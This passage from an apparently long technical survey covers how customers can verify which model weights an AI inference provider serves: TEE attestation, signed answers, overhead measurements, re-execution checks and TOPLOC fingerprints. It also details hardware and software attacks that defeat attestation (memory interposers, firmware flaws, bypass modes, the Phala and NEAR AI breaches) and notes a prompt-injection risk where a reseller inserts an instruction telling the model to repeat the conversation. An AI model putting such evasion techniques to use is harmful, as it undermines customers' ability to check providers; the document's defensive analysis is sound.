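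The public key in the report prevents this. The program on A generated the key pair, and the private key never leaves A's protected memory. If the customer encrypts the prompt to that key, B can't read it and so can't answer it. This technique, called channel binding, usually uses the key from TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Cai and colleagues' endpoint publishes a hash of its TLS key next to the measurement, and the customer checks that the connection uses the same key.

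The encrypted connection also has to end inside the TEE. Many web services decrypt traffic at a load balancer and pass it on internally. If the load balancer is an ordinary machine, the provider can do anything with the prompt once it is decrypted, even if the machine behind the load balancer produces a valid attestation report.

A TLS connection provides evidence only to the customer who made it. Both sides hold the same session keys, so the customer could have forged the transcript, and an auditor can't rely on it. Duddu and He's program therefore signs each answer. The signed hash covers the system prompt, the customer's input, the model's digest and the output, so nobody can attach a valid signature to a different question or an altered reply. If the system prompt is secret, its owner publishes a commitment to it so that customers can at least see whether it has changed.

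Signed answers also limit what a router or reseller can do. An intermediary that only passes along encrypted messages can't read the prompt, and it can't change the answer or substitute its own model without detection, though it can still delay or drop messages and observe their size and timing. A reseller could also send requests to an attested machine that runs a cheaper model and has a valid report for that model. Customers are protected only if they compare the weight digest with the one they expect, and software that only displays "attested" would miss the swap. The intermediary can also send a false bill unless the signed answer includes the token count.

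Many resellers need to read the messages, for example to translate between API formats, add instructions or filter replies. The encrypted channel then ends at the reseller, and the customer has to trust the reseller or ask it for its own attestation. Duddu and He's system has a similar problem, because a second model checks each answer for private information and a rewriting step removes any that the model finds. The system signs each step separately, and each signature includes the previous one. A customer can therefore trace the final text back to the original answer and see that a second model rewrote it. The same method would work for a reseller willing to run its filter in a TEE.

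### What the provider has to publish

The weights can stay secret because customers need only their digest, but Cai and colleagues require the inference program to be open source. A measurement is a hash, and customers can tell which program is running only if they can match that hash to a known program. They therefore also need to be able to build the program themselves and get the same measurement, or to download the finished program and hash it.

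With a closed model, the digest alone proves little. Cai and colleagues treat the model's name as an alias for one set of weights and have the program check that the name always maps to the same hash. This catches a provider that swaps the model after the customer's first visit, but not one that served a poor model from the start. A training lineage that ends at the same digest would cover that second case.

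Imamura proposes attaching test results to the digest instead. A public auditing program, running in a TEE with a confidential GPU, runs a benchmark on the secret weight file, such as one for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. The processor signs the score and the digest of the weights together. If a customer later finds the same digest in a report from the production server, the score applies to the model in service. The server's report needs a fresh random number, but the audit report does not, because it describes a completed test.

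A provider that also wants to keep its server code secret needs two such certificates, and Imamura's design connects them as follows.

- A public build program takes the secret source code in a TEE, compiles it, and certifies that source code with digest h_S produces a server with measurement m_B.
- A public auditing program takes the same source code, runs the agreed tests, and certifies the results for h_S.
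- The customer checks that the running server has measurement m_B and that both certificates name the same h_S and the same build settings.

The customer never sees the code, but has to trust the two public programs and judge what the tests are worth. Most code scanners look for common security mistakes. To support the binding claim, the audit would have to show, much more specifically, that the server always hashes the weights it uses and never uses any others. A formal proof of this, checked inside the TEE, would be good evidence, but a clean result from a general scanner would be very weak evidence. Imamura also warns that a developer can run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so customers should specify in advance which audit they require.

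Imamura's prototype is far from this. It runs a syntax check and the security scanner Bandit on a Python script inside SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, and signs the result. It doesn't involve a language model. For now, an open server with closed weights looks much easier to verify than a closed server.

### Which designs identify the model

Companies often describe confidential computing as a way to keep data private, and a system can do that well without giving customers any evidence about the weights. For example, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanies a report written with the security firm Pattern Labs, has two aims, to protect the weights from theft and to keep user data private.

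In that plan, an API server decrypts each prompt, processes it, re-encrypts it and sends it to the inference server. A small trusted program on the inference server, the loader, runs in its own virtual machine, where it decrypts the prompts and weights and passes them to the AI chip. A trusted platform module, a security chip that records measured boot, attests to the loader's software, and a key server releases keys only if the attestation is correct. The rest of the inference server, which is much larger, stays outside the loader's virtual machine and handles only encrypted data. It can have the loader run code on the chip, but only code signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires review by several engineers. Because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, Anthropic relies for now on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates the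 virtual machines.

None of this gives a customer a digest of the weights. The loader doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so its measurement would presumably be the same for a large model and a small one. The loader handles the decrypted weights, so it could hash them and sign the digest, but the published plan doesn't include that step. Outsiders would also need a way to check the loader's code. Anthropic is exploring arrangements that would help, in which other parties validate the code and run their own key servers, but it calls the work early research and doesn't commit to any particular feature. Its work on model identity has gone into FlashProve instead.

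| Design | What it attests about the model | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint of Cai and colleagues | One weight hash for each model name | An endpoint serving Llama 3 8B |
| Imamura's Attestable Audit | Weight digest, with test results attached | A prototype that audits Python scripts |
| Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment | Digest of base model and adapter, included in each signed answer | A prototype with models of 7 to 9 billion weights |
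| Anthropic's plan | Nothing that customers can check | Early research |

### How much confidential mode slows a server

The signatures take almost no time. On an H100 with Intel TDX, Duddu and He found that generating a new hardware report for each step added 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time of one of their applications. They reduced this to 0.003 to 0.005% by having the processor attest to a signing key once, then signing everything afterwards with that key. Their system can also arrange the answers to several customers in a Merkle tree and sign only the root.

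Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for servers that keep one model loaded, as did *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and the B200 to the newer Blackwell generation.

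| GPUs | Model | Requests at once | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 15.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Llama 3 8B | 64 | 2.9% | Cai and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
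| 4 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 64–128 | 5.4% | Asad and Grunseid |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode, so it accounts for little of the large loss with standard software. Asad and Grunseid found that each command the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in this mode. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step that generates a token, and the added delay lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a unit removes most of this delay. The standard software behind the 34 to 39% figure also made the GPU wait while each new token travelled back to the processor. The patches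 let the GPU keep working during the transfer.

With several GPUs, the total loss also depends on how much data they exchange, because encryption reduces the bandwidth of the links between them by 10 to 18%. They exchange a lot at once when reading a prompt, and this slowdown is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. With eight GPUs and 256-token answers, the loss rose to 14.4%. The low figures in the table are realistic for long answers on carefully configured servers, but a provider that switches on confidential mode without this configuration could lose a third of its capacity. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did not measure attestation or start-up time.

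The Hopper measurements all come from single GPUs running small models. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory and that the direct links between H100s are unprotected, so confidential traffic between them has to take a slower route through the host. A model too large for one H100 would probably slow down much more than the table suggests. For small models, a provider may not need a GPU. With small batches, running Llama 2 7B on a confidential CPU cost as little as half as much per token as on a confidential H100, but this advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128.

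Switching between models also takes longer in confidential mode, because the weights have to cross the encrypted link each time. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 take turns serving three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode. When requests had to finish within 40 seconds, the server met the deadline for about 50% of them in confidential mode and about 70% without it. This slowdown affects providers that offer many rarely used models on few GPUs. They would also have to hash the weights again at each switch or keep a verified copy in protected memory.

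### A trusted processor that checks an ordinary GPU

Most GPUs have no confidential mode. A provider can still use such a GPU if a confidential virtual machine on the CPU checks its results. Older systems of this kind have the GPU multiply the matrices and check the products with a method that Freivalds published in 1977. To test whether Y = XW, the trusted program picks a secret random vector v and compares X(Wv) with Yv. This takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices again.

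The toy layer from the section on proofs illustrates this check. X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the correct Y has rows (2, 7) and (6, 6). With v = (2, 5), Wv is (9, 15), and X(Wv) and Yv are both (39, 42). If the GPU had used substitute weights with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), its Y would have rows (4, 7) and (7, 6). Yv would then be (43, 44), and the trusted program would reject the result because it doesn't match (39, 42).

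Attention is harder to handle this way, because it applies an exponential function to a table of scores that grows with the square of the prompt's length. Older systems compute the exponentials on the processor and move the whole table back and forth. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, present VeriAttn, which leaves the exponentials to the GPU and checks them as well. If the scores in a row are s₁, s₂ and so on, the GPU should return yᵢ = exp(sᵢ). The trusted program holds secret random whole numbers aᵢ and checks that

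log(y₁^a₁ · y₂^a₂ · …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

to within a small tolerance. For scores 0, 1 and 2 and secret numbers 3, 1 and 2, the right side is 5. The correct exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and they give 5 on the left too. If the GPU returned 3 in place of 2.718, the left side would be about 5.10. The numbers have to stay secret because a dishonest provider could otherwise choose several errors that cancel out. The program needs one logarithm per row instead of an exponential for every score.

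On Qwen3-14B, these checks and a floating-point version of Freivalds' method were 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the work on the processor. They caught all 1,000 faults that Chen and colleagues introduced in each test and rejected none of the 1,000 honest runs. Each fault changed a value by 1%, or by 0.01 if the value was below 1. The errors were random, so the tests don't show that the checks would catch a provider that carefully keeps its changes within the tolerance.

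VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than the older approach and 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than the processor alone. These tests used 6,000-token prompts and models with 3 to 14 billion weights on one Nvidia H20 GPU. Chen and colleagues don't compare VeriAttn with ordinary GPU serving, so it is unclear how much speed a provider would lose by adopting it.

VeriAttn's own checks cover attention, which combines values the model has already computed and uses no weights directly. The weights are used in the matrix products before and after attention, which VeriAttn leaves to the older check. That check uses the trusted program's own copy of the weights, so a GPU that ran a different model would fail it. VeriAttn doesn't describe a weight digest, but the trusted program could hash its copy at start-up and include the hash in its attestation, as it would with a confidential GPU.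 The weights and prompts are unencrypted on the GPU. That is acceptable for a provider that uses its own GPUs and only has to prove which model it runs, but not for customers who also want to keep their prompts from the provider.

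## What hardware attestation depends on and how it has failed

A chip's signature on an attestation is weak evidence unless all the hardware and software that the attestation relies on worked correctly. This hardware and software is called the trusted computing base. The table lists its parts for one attested endpoint, where m is again the software measurement and h is the digest of the weights.

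| Part | What it does | What a failure does to the binding claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's root keys | Vouch for the key in each genuine chip | A thief can sign reports with any m and any h |
| Firmware | Sets up memory protection and produces reports | The host can change weights in memory or forge reports |
| Physical custody | Keeps people away from the chip and its memory | Someone can extract a chip's key or alter its memory |
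| Boot chain | Measures whatever starts before the server program | Unmeasured code can load other weights while m stays correct |
| Server software | Hashes the weights, runs the model, signs answers | h no longer describes the weights behind the answer |
| Build process | Turns public source code into the running program | m belongs to a program that differs from the code people read |
| Client's checks | Compare m, h and the keys with the expected values | The customer accepts an answer that no genuine report covers |

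A stolen root key would do the most damage because it would affect every machine from that maker at once. Most of the failures that researchers and attackers have found are further down the table.

### Flaws in firmware, start-up, builds and clients

AMD's SEV-SNP relies on a separate security processor to set up a table that records which virtual machine owns which memory. *Mior* (2026) is an attack that leaves this protection uninitialised while the start-up checks still pass. A malicious hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines, can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The attack needs only software, so a provider that runs its own hypervisor could use it. When a chip maker fixes a flaw like this with new firmware, clients also have to refuse reports from the old firmware.

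The boot chain can fail because of a single unmeasured setting. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system for running AI on private messages. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how an insider at Meta could have used an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, to make the system load malicious code. Nothing measured the variable, so the attestation would still have passed. At a model endpoint, the same gap would let an insider load a second model or report a false digest. Meta now restricts the characters these variables can contain and checks for dangerous variables by name.

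Phala hosts confidential virtual machines. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the company's management API, patched on 1 June, that allowed unauthorised changes to customers' machines. An attacker replaced the script that runs before launch with one that copied the machines' secrets, and saving the change restarted the machines, which ran the new script. Phala maintains that the attestation chain was not affected, but an intact chain protects customers only if it measures the script and someone checks the report again after the restart.

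A build is reproducible if outsiders can repeat it and get the same measurement. Google Cloud's virtual-machine firmware isn't reproducible. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google builds its own variant with a proprietary toolchain, and nobody has done the work to make it reproducible. A malicious compiler could also add code that doesn't appear in the source, so Imamura counts the build tools as part of the trusted computing base.

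A client can complete its checks and still end up at the wrong machine, because the attestation protocol establishes which software is running but not which server the client has reached. The previous section described how a key in the report ties the report to the customer's connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that casts doubt on how well this works. The researchers tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one.

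### Physical attacks on server memory

Server TEEs encrypt their memory, so someone who taps the wires should see only scrambled data. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Access it needed | Systems | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer on DDR4, an older type of memory | Intel SGX | Secrecy of memory |
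| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Integrity of memory, and AMD's attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer on DDR5, the current type, and control of the operating system's kernel | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy of memory, including attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief access to fit an interposer on DDR5, and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Integrity of memory, and Intel TDX's attestation |

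WireTap and TEE.fail only listen to the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM also changes which memory the processor reaches, which lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted data, according to The Hacker News (2025). Keysight (2025) reports that Battering RAM made AMD's security processor attest a virtual machine with a backdoor as genuine.

TEE.fail also works on current servers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes an account in which the attack takes three minutes. The attack's most serious result for the binding claim is the theft of attestation keys. SecurityWeek notes that an attacker can also use the stolen keys against Nvidia's confidential mode, so a genuine GPU doesn't make up for a compromised processor.

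DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee. The processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that it is current (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). An interposer board drops some writes, and the processor keeps using old data. The board costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On TDX, the researchers overwrote the launch measurement, so that an attacker's machine could pass as a trusted one. They also read a victim's memory and switched a victim into debug mode, but they showed these two results only under TDX's default memory setting.

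Intel's response to the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason.

That is a reasonable position if the customer rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears remote intruders. It fits the binding claim badly, because the customer wants evidence against the provider, who may own the building. A provider could open one machine, extract its key, and use it to sign reports for any number of ordinary servers running a smaller model. The reports would probably all trace back to the same chip, so anyone who collected them could notice that one machine appeared to serve an enormous number of customers. An individual customer sees only their own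 reports and wouldn't notice.

### The November 2026 breaches at Phala and NEAR AI

In November, attackers broke into two providers of attested inference without needing an interposer. An experiment by the security company Dragos revealed the Phala case. Dragos planted unique links and credentials in about two million prompts between July and November and watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers for months without the providers' knowledge. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them from its platform. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced the removals without naming the providers.

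Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says the three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala sells only TEE-based inference, and Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software in a bypass mode.

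The known harm at Phala was to privacy, but the bypass also removed the evidence that the API served the claimed weights, because a server outside its protected mode can run any weights its operator chooses. Customers could have caught this only if the attestation report showed the mode and their software rejected unprotected servers. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, and Miller found no OpenRouter traffic after 11 November.

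NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, attributes a breach to a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models inside a TEE. The vulnerability let an attacker run code on one inference server and move from there into other systems. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. On 8 November, the attacker could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials.

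Miller explains that SGLang's route for updating the weights of a running model turns the data it receives back into running code. An administrator's password is meant to protect the route, but NEAR AI's configurations never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, the attacker used a second bug to get past NEAR AI's proxy, reached one of the administrative routes and ran malicious code.

Earlier in the year, Orca Security had found three similar weaknesses in SGLang. Two of them let anyone run code without logging in on a server that exposed certain features to the network. Serving programs like SGLang are large and change often, and their makers design them mainly for speed. They are probably where further flaws in the trusted computing base are most likely.

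### Weights that change after the report

NEAR AI reported stolen data, not altered weights. But an attacker who can run code inside the server can also write to the memory that holds the model, and an operator could change the weights through a working update route without exploiting a bug.

Suppose a server starts with weights whose digest is h₁ and puts h₁ in its reports. Later, someone loads weights with digest h₂. The server's code is the same, so m doesn't change. If the program hashed the weights only at start-up, as Duddu and He's program does, it keeps reporting h₁. The customer's fresh random number shows that the report is new, but the digest in it may still be out of date.

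Hashing the weights again at intervals would narrow the gap. At Duddu and He's hashing speed, hourly checks would take up 1.6% of the time for a model with 8 billion weights and roughly 15% for one with 70 billion. They would still miss a swap reversed before the next check.

It is better for the attested code to forbid changes, which means building the server without an update route and loading the weights only once. If the provider needs to update running servers, the code can instead add each new digest to the append-only register described in the previous section before it loads the weights. With a starting value of R₀, the register goes through these values:

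R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ h₁), then R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ h₂).

A customer who expects only h₁ computes R₁, finds R₂ in the signed report and rejects the report. Loading the original weights again gives a third value, H(R₂ ‖ h₁), so the swap remains visible until the machine restarts. The customer needs reports from both before and after the answer, because the swap could have happened in between.

The register catches an operator who uses the official update route, but an intruder who already runs code in the server can skip the logging step and write to the model's memory directly. Preventing this would require denying the serving program access to the logging code and permission to overwrite the weights, which is hard to arrange on a GPU. Otherwise the evidence has to come from outside the machine, for example from running the same request on a trusted copy of the weights.

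### What volunteer auditors caught and missed

Because NEAR AI publishes its code and configurations, outsiders had a chance to find the open route before the attacker did. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. According to Miller, teemoon noted in August that SGLang's control routes needed no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. teemoon later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack. The reviewers hadn't noticed that one of the routes could run code, or that a flaw in the proxy let requests through.

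Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed a flaw in Venice, which resells private inference. Venice encrypts prompts and answers, but the key for encrypting the answer is sent outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. Someone who controlled that server could substitute their own key and read the answers. If nothing inside the TEE signs the answer, they could presumably also change it before passing it on. KTibow, the researcher who found the flaw, also warned that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction into the conversation telling the model to repeat everything so far. The attested model would then compute its answer from the wrong prompt x.

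Volunteers reliably found missing passwords in configuration files, but they rarely managed the much harder task of following a request through two programs and seeing that it ends in code execution. There has also been little professional review. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, which underlies both NEAR AI's and Phala's services, and of no bug bounty at a private inference provider that covers it. A customer who reads that anyone can inspect the code should therefore ask whether anyone competent has had time to do so.

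### Serving one model on several kinds of chip

Attestation also requires hardware that supports it. Among the chips in large-scale use, Nvidia's H100 and B200 most clearly do. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after attestation passes, as Asad and Grunseid note. Large providers also serve models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, where it is much less clear what an outside customer could check.

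Suppose a provider handles 60% of its requests on attested GPUs and the rest on other chips. It could serve a substitute model for the other 40% without forging anything, and every report from the attested machines would still be genuine. It could even route auditors' requests to the attested machines and ordinary customers' requests to the others. A client therefore has to treat any answer without a report as unverified, however many valid reports it has received before.

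Even if every chip type supports attestation, one registry entry may not be enough. Providers often store the weights in different number formats on different hardware. Each format has a different h, which needs its own link to the lineage's final commitment C. The server software and its measurement m will also differ.

The simplest solution is probably to give the attested machines their own endpoint name, so that customers who need the evidence can choose that endpoint. The provider would lose some freedom to balance its load and would have to keep enough attested machines for those customers. It could cover the other chips with a different method, such as proofs of inference or re-execution, but customers would then have to understand two kinds of evidence for one model.

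### The case for attestation

None of these failures makes an attested server worse than an ordinary one. On an ordinary server, the model can be changed by any employee with the right access, an intruder or, if the machine is rented, the host. With attestation, they have to defeat the chip's protections, find a flaw in the attested code, or get a harmful change past the people who check it. The past two years have shown that some of them can do this, but far fewer than can change the model on an ordinary server. Attestation slows a well-configured server only slightly, and a customer can check the report before sending a prompt.

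Attestation also leaves a record. Miller describes public logs that keep certificates and code changes, so an auditor can later find out what ran on a given day. After the breach at NEAR AI, outsiders could find the missing password in the company's public files instead of relying on its account. The Dragos findings also concerned several ordinary providers, and OpenRouter noted that some of the affected providers had published nothing.

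Even perfect hardware protects customers only if the provider switches attestation on and keeps it on, which did not happen at Phala. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 50 defences and found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider by themselves. Customers can only refuse to use a server that doesn't offer attestation. Refusing puts some pressure on a provider when the customer is a gateway that supplies most of its traffic, but not much when the customer is a single user.

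### Which measure answers which failure

| Failure | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack or extracted chip key | Proof of the machine's location, with an independent host | Collusion with the host |
| Flawed firmware | Updates, and clients that refuse old versions | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Unmeasured setting or bypass mode | Measuring every input, and clients that refuse developer modes | Clients that don't check |
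| Flaw in the server software | A smaller server program, paid audits, refusal of vulnerable versions | Flaws that the auditors miss |
| Weights changed after start-up | No update route, or a register of every change | An intruder who runs code inside the server |
| Program that differs from its source | Reproducible builds | A malicious compiler, or bad code in plain sight |
| Diverted connection | Checking which machine answered, as well as its software | Compromise of that machine |

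Public logs support most of these measures. Imamura describes rules that reject a machine if its log of measured files includes a library version with a known severe flaw. A client could use such a rule to refuse any server running the vulnerable version of SGLang. A log of every production server's reports would also let auditors check for servers in a developer mode. This works only if clients refuse servers whose reports aren't in the log, because otherwise a provider could leave out the reports it wanted to hide.

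Developers who hand their weights to another company may also want to control which machines can decrypt them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal for this from the company OPAQUE. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it doesn't show that the scheme works on a production server.

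Physical attacks are the hardest to address because chip makers treat them as out of scope. An attestation report from a rented machine shows that the chip is genuine, but not necessarily who is guarding it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Google Cloud's attestation had no real endorsement from Google as the operator for either TDX or SEV-SNP. The Proof of Cloud project tries to use witnesses to connect a TEE to a cloud operator, even if the operator offers no such proof.

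This would help a provider that rents its servers, because it would then need the cloud company's staff to help fit an interposer. A provider with its own data centre can still open its machines after proving exactly where they are. Its customers would need an outside party to guard the machines, or evidence that doesn't depend on the hardware.

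## Re-running logged responses with a copy of the weights

A second machine with the same weights can check an endpoint without cryptographic proofs or special hardware. It takes a logged request and response, runs the model again and compares the results. This re-execution check takes less computation than generating the original response, because the checker already has the whole text and can feed it through the model in a single pass, known as prefill. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of generating text.

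### Who holds the copy and who keeps the log

Anyone with enough GPUs can run a copy of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the checker will usually be a separate machine inside the developer's company. An outside auditor could also run the check on the developer's premises, or the copy could run in a TEE, where the auditor would trust the hardware instead of holding the weights.

The checker must first recompute the lineage's final commitment from the copy, then apply any declared conversion to lower precision. A checker who skipped these steps and accepted a file from the provider would learn only that the endpoint matches that file.

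Re-running logged responses can show which model served customers only if the log contains the replies they received. A provider could answer customers with a small model, then run the real one and log its replies instead. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the server that talks to customers records every input, output and random seed in an append-only log, which the machines running the model can't edit. That works inside a company whose inference servers may be compromised. An outside auditor who distrusts the whole company needs either entries that customers can confirm, such as signed responses that they keep, or a recording device on the network cable.

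### Why the same weights give different outputs

Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The processor rounds correctly in both cases. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference like this can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from different preceding text.

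A GPU splits a long sum among many small units and combines their partial results. The grouping depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip. Serving software chooses kernels and their settings partly by how many requests it is handling, so other customers' traffic can change the last digits of the numbers computed for a reply. Different chips also group additions differently in their circuits. A checker can save time by reading the prompt and reply together instead of generating the reply again, but this also changes the grouping. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sums for a 100-token prompt and 50 generated tokens are grouped differently from those for 150 tokens read at once.

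These differences often change the text. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school math problems at three levels of load. With the serving program's standard settings, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33.

Most of this variation is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, repeated runs on unmodified serving software and got identical bits whenever the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were the same, even on two different cards of the same type. The only true randomness came from some kernels for integer-quantized weights, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. There may be other sources, since Lim and Yong repeated GPU runs of a fixed model on a fixed input and only 16 of 20 matched the first run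 token for token. They have not identified the kernel responsible.

If Cankaya is right, the provider can keep its fast kernels and record only the batch size, one whole number per pass through the model. An auditor with the same type of GPU and the same software could then demand an exact match. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and confirmed it on a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. An auditor could use this approach to check a provider's work without owning the same chips, though presumably much more slowly.

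Re-running responses from mixture-of-experts models may require more information than the batch size. Karvonen and colleagues note that the experts a token uses can depend on the other requests in the batch. Cankaya also tested models of this type and never saw the content of neighbouring requests make a difference. The effect probably depends on whether the serving program limits how many tokens each expert may take.

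### Kernels that ignore the batch

The provider can also remove the dependence on traffic by using batch-invariant kernels. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the size of the batch, the other requests in it or the request's position. This is usually done by using the same order of additions for every batch size, which rules out many of the fastest kernels.

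Early measurements suggested that making output repeatable would slow serving considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication was 63% slower than the standard one, and that a single request needing repeatable output forced its whole batch onto the slow kernels, cutting throughput by 56%. *BlockLock* (2026) measured more than twice the normal latency in the batch-invariant mode of the serving program vLLM. In tests with groups of four requests, it reduced the extra latency to 5.4–6.9% by keeping the batch shape fixed and leaving the kernels unchanged.

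Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs change with the batch because the server switches between kernels. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel and sets them to constants before serving starts. On models with 30 and 70 billion weights, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. The largest ratios come from overloaded servers with growing queues. When each system ran within its own capacity, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent on the workloads tested.

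Detent also makes the check that needs less compute, recomputing a reply in one pass, exact. Xin and colleagues generated 512 randomly sampled replies with fixed seeds, and all 512 matched bit for bit when recomputed this way, even for the 70-billion-weight model on four GPUs. Throughput in these tests was 8 to 16% lower than with the standard settings. The guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware, software and fixed values. The provider has to tune those values to its traffic, and in the worst case Xin and colleagues measured, values tuned for another kind of traffic made replies take about four times as long.

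Exact re-execution now looks practical for a provider that controls its whole system. An auditor who compares several providers, each with its own chips and software, still needs a method that tolerates small differences in the results.

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the largest activations

Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes between the prompt and the reply. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares only the few largest, because rounding disturbs small activations much more than large ones.

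1. While generating, the provider looks at the output of the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and picks out the 128 largest values and their positions.
2. It computes a polynomial, in modular arithmetic, that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value.
3. It sends the polynomial's coefficients, which with one extra number take up 258 bytes.
4. The checker runs the prompt and reply through its own copy and finds its own 128 largest values.
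5. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values.

The polynomial saves space because the provider doesn't have to send the positions. If there were only two values, 5 at position 2 and 7 at position 4, the line 3 + x would pass through both, and the provider would send only the coefficients, 3 and 1. A checker that found the same positions would recover 5 and 7.

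A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For the common 16-bit format, the checker rejects the reply if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it also rejects the reply if the mean difference between mantissas is above 10 units or the median is above 8. Honest runs stayed well inside these limits, and at least 100 exponents always matched across three types of attention kernel.

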